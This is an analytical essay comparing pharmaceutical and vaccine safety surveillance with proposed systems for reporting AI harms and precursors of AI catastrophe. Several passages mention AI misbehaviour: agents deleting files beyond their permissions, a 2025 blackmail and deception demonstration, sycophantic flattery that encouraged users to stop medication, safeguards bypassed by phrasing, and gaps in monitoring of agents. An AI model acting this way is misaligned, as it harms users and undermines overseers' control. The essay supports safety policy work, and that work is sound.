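The two countries vaccinated and counted cases differently, so the columns shouldn't match exactly. But the two vaccines appear to carry the same risk for young men in the VAERS column, while in the French records Moderna's risk is more than three times Pfizer's. *Myocarditis or Pericarditis Following mRNA COVID-19 Vaccination* reports that a Danish study found the risk about five times as high with Moderna in males aged 12 to 39, and that the Vaccine Safety Datalink also found a higher risk with Moderna. A country with enough of both vaccines could use that information to offer young men the safer one.

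### What Vioxx hid

Intussusception and myocarditis both appeared within days of a dose in people who seldom get them. Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, caused heart attacks and strokes. Many of its users were older patients with arthritis, some of whom would have had heart attacks anyway.

A trial in 2000 gave the first strong hint that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks. About 0.4% of the patients on Vioxx had one, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected people, and without a placebo group the trial couldn't rule that out. A later trial compared Vioxx with a placebo in about 2,600 people with a history of bowel polyps. It found around 15 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 1,000 patients a year on Vioxx, against 8 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

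A doctor with 50 such patients would expect 0.4 of these events a year without the drug and 0.75 with it. No doctor could notice that difference in a clinic, and one whose 68-year-old patient has a heart attack has little reason to blame a painkiller. Most of the extra cases would never have been reported, and those that were would have looked like the heart attacks reported with many other drugs in the same age group. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues later used Kaiser Permanente's records in California to estimate that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, whereas RotaShield was withdrawn after about a hundred cases of bowel obstruction.

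Spontaneous reports are good at finding rare, distinctive harms and poor at finding a modest increase in a common one. The reverse is true of health records. By Kulldorff and Silva's figures, reliably detecting a 50% increase in risk takes enough surveillance to expect around 100 cases at the normal rate. For intussusception in the week after a dose, that means about 10 million doses. For heart attacks and strokes, at 8 per 1,000 patients a year, it means about 12,500 patients taking a drug for a year, a tiny fraction of the number who took Vioxx.

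The expected number of cases is again hard to estimate. If doctors give a new painkiller mostly to sicker patients, those patients will have more heart attacks whatever the drug does. Such bias could hardly ever explain a thirtyfold increase, but it can create or conceal a doubling. That is why the placebo trial was such important evidence.

In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a monitoring system based on health records, which became Sentinel. Participating insurers and health systems keep their own data. The FDA sends them a computer program, and they run it and send back totals. *Intussusception Risk after Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants* describes an early project that searched three health plans' billing codes for intussusception after the two newer rotavirus vaccines, then checked the cases against medical records. Companies had tested those vaccines in more than 60,000 infants,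 enough to detect a risk the size of RotaShield's. But the FDA's Sentinel Initiative notes that the confidence interval from testing one of them still ran from 0.4 to 6.4 times the normal risk, and studies in other countries later found an increase with both.

### What AI developers can count

Drug regulators struggle to find out how many people took a drug, but a company that runs a chatbot knows how many people used each version, how often and for how long. It also has the conversations, unless it deletes them. Anthropic, for instance, has a tool called Clio that groups its users' conversations by subject.

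OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known rates of this kind. The numbers of people in the last column are based on the company's weekly users at the time, about 800 million according to Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics.

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Share of messages | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
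| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. No reporting system would have produced these figures, because very few people report their own psychosis to the company that makes the software.

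OpenAI's estimates count people who show signs of distress, many of whom would be in distress without a chatbot, so they aren't rates of harm from ChatGPT. Like a count of heart attacks among Vioxx patients with no placebo group for comparison, they can't show whether ChatGPT makes psychosis or suicide more common, less common or neither.

Detection is unreliable for something so rare. Suppose one user in 1,000 truly shows signs of suicidal planning, and a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag about 1,800 of a million users, and more than half of those flags would be mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off, and says its definitions will change and future figures may not be comparable with these. It also estimates that an update cut the share of poor responses in these conversations by 65% to 80%. But OpenAI wrote the definition of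 a poor response, and the clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

In May 2026, OpenAI described efforts to recognise risk that becomes clear only over time, through signs spread across messages that may each look ordinary. This makes counting harder, because better detection would raise the measured rate even if nobody's condition had changed, much as better records once distorted the seizure rates in the Vaccine Safety Datalink.

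Developers' own rates would be more useful if they compared one version with another. Suppose the old version of a coding agent deleted files outside its folder once in 100,000 sessions, and a new version runs 500,000 sessions on its first day. At the old rate, the expected number of deletions is 5. If the logs show 15, the statistic is 6.5 and the company can withdraw the update that evening. It could also give the new version to a random half of its users, which would remove most of the bias that makes drug records hard to interpret. Outsiders could check these figures if the company had to answer questions about its logs as Sentinel's partners do, by sending totals but not the conversations.

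### Testing reports against a known population

Regulators and charities usually have no access to the logs. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose a method that requires outsiders to know only the makeup of the system's users, such as the share who are women over 65. If a group's share of the reports is much larger than its share of the users, the system may be harming that group more than others.

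The method tests each group every time a report comes in. In the version that worked best, the analyst starts with an imaginary dollar for each group and repeatedly bets that the next report will come from that group. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and the analyst wants to know if it files more than 20% of reports, twice its share of users. With a moderate stake, a report from the group might multiply the money by 1.4 and any other report by 0.9. If the group's true share of reports were 20%, the bets would break even on average. If its share were 50%, the dollar would grow past $290 after about 50 reports.

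The threshold for 29 groups is $290. A bettor who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever reaching $290, so the chance of any false flag across the 29 groups is at most 10%, however often the analyst checks.

Dai and colleagues ran this test on VAERS reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccines, in the order the reports arrived. They used 29 groups defined by age and sex, along with CDC data on who had been vaccinated. Every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first.

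| Share of reports, relative to share of vaccinated people | Reports needed (betting method) | Date of flag in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 times | 61 | 23 March |
| More than 2.5 times | 69 | 28 March |
| More than 3 times | 80 | 5 April |

A faster test with looser guarantees needed 34 reports for the lowest threshold, a count reached on 22 February. The most cautious test needed 111 reports for the highest threshold, a count reached on 20 April. US officials announced a signal on 27 May.

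The dates make the method look better than it should, because the researchers already knew to look at myocarditis. Even without vaccination, young men get myocarditis more often than other people, so some excess would appear even if the vaccines were harmless. The method shows who is over-represented among the reports, but determining whether the product is the reason still requires a background rate.

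Their second example is closer to everyday AI. Mortgage applicants don't file reports about refusals, so the researchers simulated them from 2019 data on 183,000 rejected applications at three of the largest US lenders. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant's debts were low for their income. With 115 groups defined by race, sex and age, the betting method needed an average of 403 to 638 reports to flag a group at 1.2 times its share, depending on who was more likely to report. The flagged groups' actual rate of this harm was 65% to 70% above average. At 1.8 times, the method needed between 4,629 and 16,425 reports.

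When people with the worst finances reported most, the fast, loose test at 1.6 times flagged groups whose true risk averaged only 5% above normal.

The method still works when some groups report more than others, if the analyst can put an upper limit on the difference. If no group files more than 1.25 times as many reports per real harm as the average, a group flagged at 1.75 times its share must have at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4 times, the average risk. That limit is an assumption that reports alone can't test. US lenders also have to disclose data about their applicants, but chatbot companies have no similar duty to say who their users are, and many don't know.

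### Heart attacks and clots among AI harms

Some everyday AI harms seldom have any cause other than AI, so a few good reports are enough to act on, as with the rare clots that led officials to pause Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Other AI harms resemble the heart attacks of Vioxx patients, which have many possible causes, so a few reports can't show what caused them.

| Harm | Resembles | What would reveal it |
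|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes files outside its folder | Clots | A few reports with logs |
| A chatbot invents court cases | Clots | A few reports with the text |
| A chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide | Clots | One transcript |
| More suicides among people who use chatbots heavily | Heart attacks | Usage data joined to death records |
| Psychosis or dependence after months of use | Heart attacks | Usage data joined to health records |
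| People see a doctor too late after wrong advice | Heart attacks | Health records of users and non-users |
| A lending program refuses one group too often | Heart attacks | The lender's records of all applicants |

Suicide appears twice because a transcript is distinctive evidence and a death, by itself, is not.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) compares two problems with ChatGPT in 2025. In April, an update made the model flatter people so much that it encouraged some to stop taking their medication. The change was sudden, affected everyone and was easy to show in a screenshot, so complaints spread on Twitter and OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation. Those accounts reached national magazines,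 but each was one family's story and there was no update to reverse. OpenAI published estimates of psychosis among its users six months later.

Jessica Dai and other researchers found that Reddit posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship grew substantially after a new model came out in May 2024. Without usage data, they couldn't say how common such use was or whether the model had caused the increase.

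The developer's denominator isn't enough for most of the heart attack group either. The Vaccine Safety Datalink works because the organisation that gives a patient a vaccine usually also treats her when she falls ill. An AI company has records of who talked to its chatbot and for how long, but hospitals hold the records of who was later admitted or died. Linking these records would need users' consent or a law, and some of the people at greatest risk might be the least willing to agree.

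## Near misses and warnings of harms that have not yet happened

Linked records can reveal a harm only after it has affected a measurable number of people. That would be too late for a catastrophe, so a reporting system would have to look for precursors, which are milder or earlier events that show a severe one is possible and help predict it. Medicine has a few precursors that work well, and they set a standard for judging possible precursors of AI catastrophes.

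### What a clean record rules out

Suppose people have used an AI model a billion times without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the true rate of catastrophes could still be as high as 3 per billion uses. If people use the model a billion times a day, that rate would mean three catastrophes a day.

A longer record without catastrophes lowers the upper bound on their rate only slowly. After D days, the bound is 3/D catastrophes a day, however many people use the model, because the number of uses cancels out. To show with 95% confidence that catastrophes happen less than once a decade, a developer would need 30 years without one. Developers replace many models within a year, and a year without a catastrophe is still consistent with a rate of up to three a year. The record then restarts from zero for the next model, which may have abilities that the old one lacked.

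This does not mean catastrophes are likely. A clean record by itself rules out only risks above the bound, and there may be other good reasons to think the risk is far lower.

The rule also assumes that every use carries the same small risk, independently of the others. Most chatbot uses, such as drafting emails, carry no risk of mass death. If only 1,000 of the billion uses came from people trying to build a weapon, and none succeeded, the rule should be applied to those 1,000 attempts, which gives a bound of 3 per 1,000. Those attempts aren't independent either, because once someone posts a way around a model's safeguards, thousands of people can copy it in a week.

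The bound also counts events regardless of their size. Three fatal drug reactions a year, which kill three people, would count the same as three AI catastrophes a year that each killed 10,000.

### Hy's law

Drug companies have a similar problem with liver failure. Most drugs withdrawn for liver damage caused death or a transplant in at most 1 in 10,000 patients, according to FDA's *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), a guide for companies running trials. A typical trial programme has 1,000 to 3,000 participants, so it will probably record no such case.

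Participants do have blood tests, and many drugs raise their levels of aminotransferases, enzymes that leak out of damaged liver cells. A rise in these enzymes is a poor warning of liver failure by itself. Nearly all the drugs that often cause liver failure raise them, but so do aspirin and statins, which rarely if ever cause it. Tacrine raises them in up to half of patients and doesn't cause liver failure.

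Hyman Zimmerman, a liver specialist, noticed that patients did much worse if they also had jaundice, the yellowing caused by a build-up of a waste product called bilirubin. Before liver transplants were available, 10% to 50% of these patients died. The liver can clear far more bilirubin than it needs to, so the level rises only when the damage is so extensive that some patients won't recover. The FDA turned this observation into a test, known informally as Hy's law. A drug meets it if:

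1. More people on the drug than in the comparison group have aminotransferases at least three times the upper limit of normal.
2. At least one of those people also has bilirubin more than twice the upper limit, with no sign of a blocked bile duct.
3. Nothing else explains the combination, such as viral hepatitis or another drug.

About one in ten patients who meet these criteria dies or needs a transplant. The calculation is therefore

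rate of fatal liver failure ≈ (Hy's law cases / participants) × 1/10

One case among 1,000 participants suggests a rate of about one death or transplant per 10,000 patients. With no cases among 3,000 participants, the rule of three puts the rate of cases below 1 in 1,000, which implies a rate of liver failure below about 1 in 10,000. Ruling out that rate by counting deaths would take 30,000 participants.

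With only one case in 1,000 patients, the 95% interval runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, so the predicted rate of liver failure could be anywhere from 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The FDA treats one case as worrying and two as highly predictive. The table applies the formula to four drugs that had at least two cases.

| Drug | Trial participants | Hy's law cases | Predicted liver failure | What happened |
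|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilevalol, for blood pressure | About 1,000 | 2 | 1 in 5,000 | The FDA did not approve it, and a study in Portugal found fatal liver injury |
| Bromfenac, a painkiller | 1,195 | 2 | 1 in 6,000 | On sale in 1997 and withdrawn in 1998, with an estimated rate of about 1 in 10,000 |
| Troglitazone, for diabetes | 2,510 | 2 | 1 in 13,000 | On sale in 1997 and withdrawn in 2000, after at least 94 reports of liver failure |
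| Ximelagatran, to prevent clots | About 7,000 | 13 | 1 in 5,000 | At least one death from liver damage in trials; never sold in the United States |

The FDA knew of no drug that had Hy's law cases and later turned out to be safe for the liver. But false alarms would be hard to discover, because a drug with two such cases now seldom reaches enough patients for anyone to show that it is safe.

The one-in-ten figure depends on which patients doctors count. Devarbhavi and Andrade (2025), in *Natural History of Idiosyncratic Drug‐Induced Liver Injury and Prognostic Models*, report that more than 10% of Hy's law patients in several national registries died or needed a transplant. But patients in registries tend to be sicker. In one sample from the Spanish registry, two thirds had jaundice and half needed hospital treatment. In a study of a general population, only 2% of the people who met the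 criteria went on to acute liver failure, and the criteria missed about a third of those who did. The FDA's figure seems about right for bromfenac, but a company that used the wrong rate could misjudge the risk by a factor of five.

Hy's law also covers only one kind of damage. Fialuridine caused modest liver injury at first, then destroyed the ability of patients' cells to produce energy, and several organs failed. Valproic acid can harm the brain through a build-up of ammonia without much rise in liver enzymes.

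Hy's law depends on scheduled blood tests more than on people's reports. Someone with abnormal results may feel well, so the FDA recommends testing everyone in early trials every two to four weeks. Regular testing is much harder to arrange once a drug is on sale. Doctors received four letters urging monthly tests for patients on troglitazone, but most didn't test regularly. Even monthly tests would have missed some cases, because in 19 of the 94 reported liver failures the patient went from normal results to irreversible damage in under a month.

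The FDA does use the reporting system for test findings. It asks companies to report any possible Hy's law case promptly as serious and unexpected, before they have ruled out other causes. The patient may not be ill, so the ordinary definition of "serious" might allow companies to report the case more slowly.

### Heart rhythm, and what makes a precursor valid

Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, the part of each heartbeat in which the heart's main chambers contract and recover. This can lead to a dangerous rhythm called torsades de pointes. Regulators began to focus on the problem in the 1990s, after otherwise healthy people died while taking the allergy drug Seldane, according to *Update on ICH E14/S7B Cardiac Safety Regulations*. Since 2005, companies have had to test most new drugs to see whether they lengthen the interval by more than about 10 milliseconds on average.

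According to Ji, Johannesen and Garnett (2025), in *FDA's insights*, the United States has not removed any drug from the market because of this dangerous heart rhythm since the rules took effect. But the rules also produce false alarms. *Vicious LQT induced by a combination of factors different from hERG inhibition* lists drugs that lengthen the QT interval or block the heart's potassium channel without causing the rhythm, such as loratadine, a common allergy tablet. Ji and colleagues, who work at the FDA, acknowledge concern that companies may have abandoned good drugs.

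A valid precursor needs a known mechanism by which the mild event leads to the severe one, and a measured conversion rate, the share of mild events that become severe. Hy's law has both, though the rate varies with the setting. QT lengthening has a mechanism but no single conversion rate, so doctors use it to decide whom to monitor but can't use it to predict how many people will die. A rise in liver enzymes alone has neither, since the liver usually adapts.

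### The accident pyramid

In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. This ratio, drawn as a triangle or pyramid, suggests that a company can prevent deaths by reducing minor accidents, and safety managers in industry have long relied on that idea. Heinrich's original data aren't available, so nobody can check the ratio.

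Yorio and Moore's *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* separates the theory into two claims, that incidents form a triangle in which minor ones outnumber major ones, and that both kinds have similar causes. The first claim has some support. Records from US mines show, with caveats, that minor incidents can help predict deaths at the same mine in a later year. A mine's minor incidents would then be a useful general sign of how well its managers run it.

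The second claim has less support. *Fatal and non-fatal occupational accidents* compared 20 fatal accidents with 79 other serious ones and found that they differed in type and cause. *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same*, a study of construction injuries, describes the evidence against a fixed ratio as very strong. Halving the number of cut fingers on a building site therefore doesn't necessarily halve the risk of a crane collapse.

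BP's refinery in Texas City is the best-known example. On 23 March 2005, contract workers returned to their trailers from a lunch celebrating the site's excellent injury record, according to Insurance Journal (2012). Shortly afterwards, an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were starting up a tower that separates liquid fuels. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid in it was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. The tower overfilled, and flammable liquid escaped through a drum and chimney meant for emergencies.

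The US Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery's managers had measured and rewarded personal safety, such as preventing falls and cuts, instead of process safety (keeping dangerous materials contained). Bill Hoyle, who had managed investigations for the board, said in Safety+Health's *A ‘significant and disturbing trend’* that the refinery had a very low injury rate while its process safety programme was "in shambles".

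The Texas City explosion had precursors, but managers were counting injuries instead. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* says the unit had a long history of releases and fires, and the full report has appendices on earlier incidents with the same emergency drum and earlier upsets during startup of the same tower. Those events were on the same causal path as the explosion. Staff had little reason to pass them on, because the refinery did not encourage people to report bad news, according to the summary of the findings in Understanding Society's *The US Chemical Safety Board* (2019).

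The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. A developer could halve the rate at which its chatbot invents court cases without learning whether the chatbot would help someone make a nerve agent. The chatbot invents cases when it lacks knowledge, but it would help with a weapon if it had the knowledge and its safeguards failed.

### Keeping the strange report

Precursors help only with dangers that people already understand well enough to look for. For other dangers, a reporting system depends on a person noticing an odd report. Kjoersvik and Bate (2022), in *Black Swan Events and Intelligent Automation for Routine Safety Surveillance*, consider what happens to such reports when software handles the intake. They take the term "black swan" from Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who uses it for events that nobody predicted, have an extreme impact, and seem predictable afterwards.

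Drug companies use software to find duplicates, correct errors and assign medical codes. Some of it learns from past reports, and the worry is that it will treat an unfamiliar report as noise. Kjoersvik and Bate give examples of how this could happen:

- Several similar and unusual reports arrive at once, and the software merges them as duplicates of one case.
- A report contains an extreme value, such as a very high dose, and the software "corrects" it.
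- The software summarises a long call or chat and leaves out the one detail that mattered.

The first is already a risk in mass vaccination campaigns.

Kjoersvik and Bate point out that a danger can surprise doctors and still produce ordinary-looking reports, and they don't conclude that companies should avoid the software. RotaShield's reports used a familiar term, intussusception, and were unusual only in number, so software would have handled them well. Practolol, a heart drug, was a harder case because it caused a previously unknown syndrome affecting the eyes, skin and abdominal lining, which early reports described in vague terms. With silicone breast implants, reports of suspected immune disorders came late or not at all, which better software can't fix.

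For cases like practolol, they recommend that software give a confidence level and pass any report it can't classify to a person. They would also run two different methods, since one may catch what the other misses, and have people review the incoming reports when they change by more than a set limit. Both men work for drug companies, an industry group funded the work, and the article has no experiment to support its argument. But the advice is cautious, and *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?* points out that fully manual review is becoming harder to sustain.

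An AI reporting system would need these protections more than a drug database does. Drug coders have an established medical vocabulary, and most new side effects fit somewhere in it. In the invented table of four AI assistants, 9,188 of the 10,000 reports fell under "Other", which is where the first report of a new kind of failure would go. An agency would probably have to use AI to read that many reports. If that AI shared a weakness with the model being reported, it might misjudge the behaviour described in the report. Staff could provide a cheap protection by reading a random sample of the "Other" reports every week, along with every report that the software had trouble classifying.

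### From hazard to harm

Wei and Heim divide the path to an AI incident into four stages. A hazard is a dangerous condition in a system. It becomes a situation when the system enters an environment where that condition matters. The situation then leads to either a near miss or a harm. The table gives two invented examples.

| Stage | A coding agent | A chatbot and a chemical weapon |
|---|---|---|
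| Hazard | It can delete files that it doesn't need for its work | A certain phrasing gets around its safeguards |
| Situation | A hospital runs it on the computer that holds patient records | Someone who wants a weapon opens an account |
| Near miss | It tries to delete the records, and an access control stops it | He gets the instructions but can't obtain an ingredient |
| Harm | The records are gone | He releases the chemical |

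Near misses are appealing because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm, and an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harms. They suggest that near misses might be similarly valuable for AI if the proportions are similar. That is a big assumption, because it relies on the pyramid. The ratio of near misses to harms might be quite different for AI, and even a fixed ratio wouldn't help if the near misses people report have different causes from the catastrophes they worry about.

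### Testing the candidates for AI

**Blocked attempts at weapon-related misuse.** Developers can count the requests for weapons help that their systems refuse. Someone who wants to build a weapon may well ask a chatbot how, but to cause harm they must then get a useful answer, obtain the materials, make the weapon work and use it. A refused request is weak evidence even that the person wants to build a weapon, because students, novelists and safety testers ask similar questions. Changes over time are also hard to interpret, because a rise in refusals might mean more dangerous users or only a stricter filter.

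There is no known rate for converting a number of blocked requests into an expected number of catastrophes. Suppose a developer blocks requests from 10,000 people in a year, 1% of them are serious about causing harm, and 5% of those find a way round the block. Five people would then get the help they wanted. If one in 10 such people went on to cause a catastrophe, there would be one every two years, but if one in 100,000 did, there would be one every 20,000 years. More reports of blocked requests wouldn't narrow that range.

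Wei and Heim mention cases reported in 2025 in which general-purpose AI helped people plan attacks with explosives. These cases show that violent people use chatbots and sometimes get answers, but not that the AI made a difference, since instructions for explosives were available long before chatbots. They are also much weaker evidence about biological weapons, which require skills and equipment that ordinary explosives don't.

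An agent exceeding its permissions is a good precursor of ordinary damage, because an agent that goes outside its assigned folder can delete what it finds there. Wei and Heim cite a 2025 case in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code. Developers could also use their logs to measure a conversion rate, the share of these violations that cause damage. If an agent exceeded its permissions 2,000 times in a month and destroyed data in 20 of those cases, the rate would be 1%. If a new version then exceeded its permissions 500 times in a week of limited release, the company could expect about five losses and fix the fault before the full release.

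It is much less clear that such events warn of an agent escaping human control. Most probably result from carelessness, as when a worker takes a short cut. If an agent deliberately worked against its operators, the cause would be different, so a falling number of careless deletions could be as misleading as the injury record at Texas City. Evidence of deception would be more relevant. Wei and Heim cite a 2025 demonstration that AI systems were capable of blackmail and deception. This establishes a hazard, but nobody has measured how often that behaviour would lead to serious harm outside a test.

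**Failed safeguards** have the clearest mechanism for leading to harm. A developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, screen its answers with a separate filter and have staff review suspicious accounts. Misuse can cause a catastrophe only if all of these layers fail, so the failure of one leaves the system measurably less protected, even if nobody was hurt.

Testers can also measure how often each layer fails, but multiplying those rates gives the rate of joint failure only if the failures are independent. If the model wrongly answers 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests and the filter misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous answers, independent failures would coincide once in a million dangerous requests. If the same trick beats both, the rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. Several instruments failed on the same day at Texas City, including an alarm whose float had corroded through. Reports of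 single failures are therefore most useful when they record what else failed at the same time and whether the causes were related.

A safeguard can also fail without any attack. In 2026, for example, outside testers found gaps in one lab's monitoring of its own agents. That finding was more like an abnormal blood test than a side effect, because someone had to look for it.

| Candidate | Known mechanism | Conversion rate to routine harm | Conversion rate to catastrophe |
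|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked weapons requests | Partly | None | None |
| Agents exceeding permissions | Yes for data loss, disputed for loss of control | Measurable from logs | None |
| Failed safeguards | Yes | Measurable for each layer | None |

The last column is empty because medicine measured its conversion rates by counting deaths. Earlier drugs had already killed some jaundiced patients, so Zimmerman could see that such patients often died. The one-in-ten rule carried over from one drug to the next because the human liver stayed the same. For AI, even a rate measured after a disaster might not last, because more capable models could raise the share of near misses that lead to harm, and better defences could lower it.

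Precursors can show whether a risk is rising or falling even when no one knows how often they lead to harm. If the number of people who get past a model's safeguards rises from 5 a year to 50, the risk has probably risen too, unless something else has made each of them less dangerous. A regulator could act on that increase, much as doctors monitor a patient whose QT interval has lengthened even though they don't know the exact chance of a fatal heart rhythm.

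Users would seldom notice or report these events, so developers would have to find most of them through regular testing and searches of their logs, as drug companies find Hy's law cases through regular blood tests. A short list of events that someone must review after a single report would also need a rule like the FDA's for possible Hy's law cases, requiring developers to report a safeguard failure before they finish working out its cause.

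## One reporting system or several for AI

Users can report wrong answers and deleted files, but developers and their staff would have to report most of the safeguard failures that might come before a catastrophe. A government that wants to hear from both could organise its reporting in one of three ways:

- (a) One office takes in every report, and one team analyses and publishes them all under the same rules.
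- (b) One office takes in every report, but severe events and near misses go to separate reviewers, with separate rules about what becomes public.
- (c) Severe events and near misses have their own systems, each with its own form, staff and database.

Design (b) looks best for AI, as long as near-miss reports go to people who can't punish anyone. The case for this design comes mostly from experience at the FDA and in aviation, and parts of it are still guesswork.

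### What to let in

Gailmard et al. and the California policy report both propose starting with a short list of severe events, so that staff don't miss serious reports among many poor ones. They could learn on clear cases and widen the list later, as the FDA did with Sentinel.

But a list can include only harms that somebody has already imagined. The California report lists the discovery of unforeseen harms as a benefit of reporting, but its advice to begin with a tightly defined set of harms makes such discoveries harder. The early reports on practolol, which vaguely described an unknown syndrome, would probably not have fitted any list. Neither would the first accounts from families whose relatives had spiritual delusions after weeks of talking to ChatGPT.

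VAERS, by contrast, accepts reports of any health problem after a vaccination, from anyone. FDA data on medical devices show how many reports such an open system can bring in and what it can catch. openFDA, the agency's public data service, counts device reports received between 13 May and 10 September 2026 by type of problem. Wrong or imprecise readings account for 161,618 and implants that failed to fuse with bone for 158,673, together more than 2,600 a day. No suitable problem code existed for 14,605 reports. A new kind of failure would probably appear first among these, and a short list of reportable problems would exclude it.

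Broad intake would be harder to manage for AI than for vaccines. A vaccination happens on a known date, and standard medical terms cover most of the health problems that can follow it. A chatbot user may see several mistakes a day, and an angry user could have an AI agent write a thousand complaints in an evening.

Much of this disagreement goes away if one separates what companies must report from what anyone may report. Gailmard and colleagues would accept voluntary reports of lesser harms, so their short list limits what companies must report more than what the agency receives. The remaining disagreement is mostly about money, because an agency has to pay people to read voluntary reports before it can learn from them.

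A short list of duties doesn't guarantee good reports. Medical device makers have had a legal duty to report for decades, yet researchers found that the FDA let some of them send "incomplete, inaccurate, and delayed" information, which left at least 12,000 adverse events uncounted (Kenner 2026, *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*). An agency that is new to AI could easily do worse.

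### The FDA's merged database

The FDA began a real-world test of combining its reporting systems when it launched AEMS in March 2026. Until then it had processed about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, which cost about $37 million a year to run. The FDA expects to save about $120 million over five years, or $24 million a year, which would cut the running cost from roughly $6 a report to $2. These figures cover operating the platforms and probably leave out most of the pay of the people who review the reports. The saving therefore suggests that merging software is worthwhile, but it is little guide to the cost of reviewing reports.

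AEMS publishes reports in close to real time, whereas the old drug database published them every quarter. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's note for companies, adds that AEMS includes reports going back to 1986, while the public device database covered only the last ten years. AEMS also draws charts and makes products easier to compare.

The merger has changed much less than the announcement suggested. Companies have the same legal duties as before, and VAERS still collects its own reports. AEMS is therefore closer to a shared interface for several systems than to design (a). Even Reed Smith, a law firm that defends drug companies, mistakenly told its readers that the FDA had immediately shut down the vaccine database.

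Critics have found two main problems so far. The first is that the vaccine dashboard leaves out most of the written account and the details of what happened to the patient, according to Fiscus, the chief medical officer of an association of immunisation managers. Those details are still in an older CDC tool, but it is harder to use. The second is that the FDA announced in May that it would stop supporting some of the country and event codes that device companies use. If a code disappears, reports of that problem may seem to stop when companies have only started filing them under another code.

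Neither problem would be hard to fix. A bigger gap is that the FDA gave no figure in its launch announcement for how quickly staff find dangers, before or after the launch, though it promised savings, faster publication and fewer requests for unreleased records. Anyone who wants to build a system for reporting AI harms on this model would need that figure most.

The FDA also plans to use AEMS for consumer complaints, reports of regulatory misconduct and whistleblower submissions, according to its page on the system. Combining these reports in one system for AI would be a mistake unless the software kept them well apart. An engineer who reports an employer's broken safeguard needs protection that a customer with a billing complaint doesn't. Both can use the same platform, but different people should have access to their reports.

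### Public reports and their misuse

Openness has benefits. All 11 systems that Gailmard and colleagues surveyed give the public access to at least some of their data. In a partnership that began in 1998, academics investigated cases alongside regulators and found serious reactions to cancer drugs and blood thinners that trials and routine monitoring had missed. Some of their findings led to new label warnings. Without public data, outsiders would have found it much harder to follow the argument over whether the FDA's method masked signals for COVID-19 vaccines.

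The drawbacks are clearest in the vaccine debate. Everyone who opens the AEMS dashboard must first accept a disclaimer about what the reports can't show. Fiscus expects more claims of vaccine injury anyway, because more people will now use the data. Reed Smith finds the disclaimer useful in court, since an expert witness who relies on the dashboard has already accepted its limits. The disclaimer probably has much less effect on someone who sees a screenshot of a chart on social media.

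Officials can also distort the reports a system receives. In CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, the physician Jake Scott objects to the US health department's plan to pay doctors for reports to VAERS and to its new clinic for people who say that vaccines harmed them. He argues that both measures collect people's beliefs about cause without checking them, so recorded injuries will rise whether or not real ones do. He does not object to making the form easier to fill in. He points out that the RotaShield reports were useful because researchers followed them up with proper studies.

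Kennedy, who is behind the plan, has strong views about the answer. *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* (Aboulenein, 2026) reports that he founded an anti-vaccine group and, in his first year as health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre until 2025, has said that he lost his job partly because he tried to stop Kennedy from having unrestricted access to VAERS, according to Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*. That is one man's account, but it bears on any AI system that promises to keep reports confidential, because a promise that a minister can override won't reassure many people.

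Publishing every AI report in real time, as AEMS does for drugs, would be reckless. Anyone who reads a report of a trick that defeats a chatbot's safeguards can use the trick until the developer fixes the flaw, a risk that a report of liver injury doesn't pose. Other reports will contain long private conversations.

A sensible compromise would be to publish in stages. Counts of routine harms for each product and version could appear immediately, alongside the number of people using it. Summaries of severe events could follow once reviewers had read them, and near misses could appear only as lessons with the details removed. The FDA already does part of this by posting a quarterly list of potential signals separately from the raw reports.

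### Aviation's confidential system

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The near miss was about as good a precursor as one could hope for, because it had the same cause as the crash.

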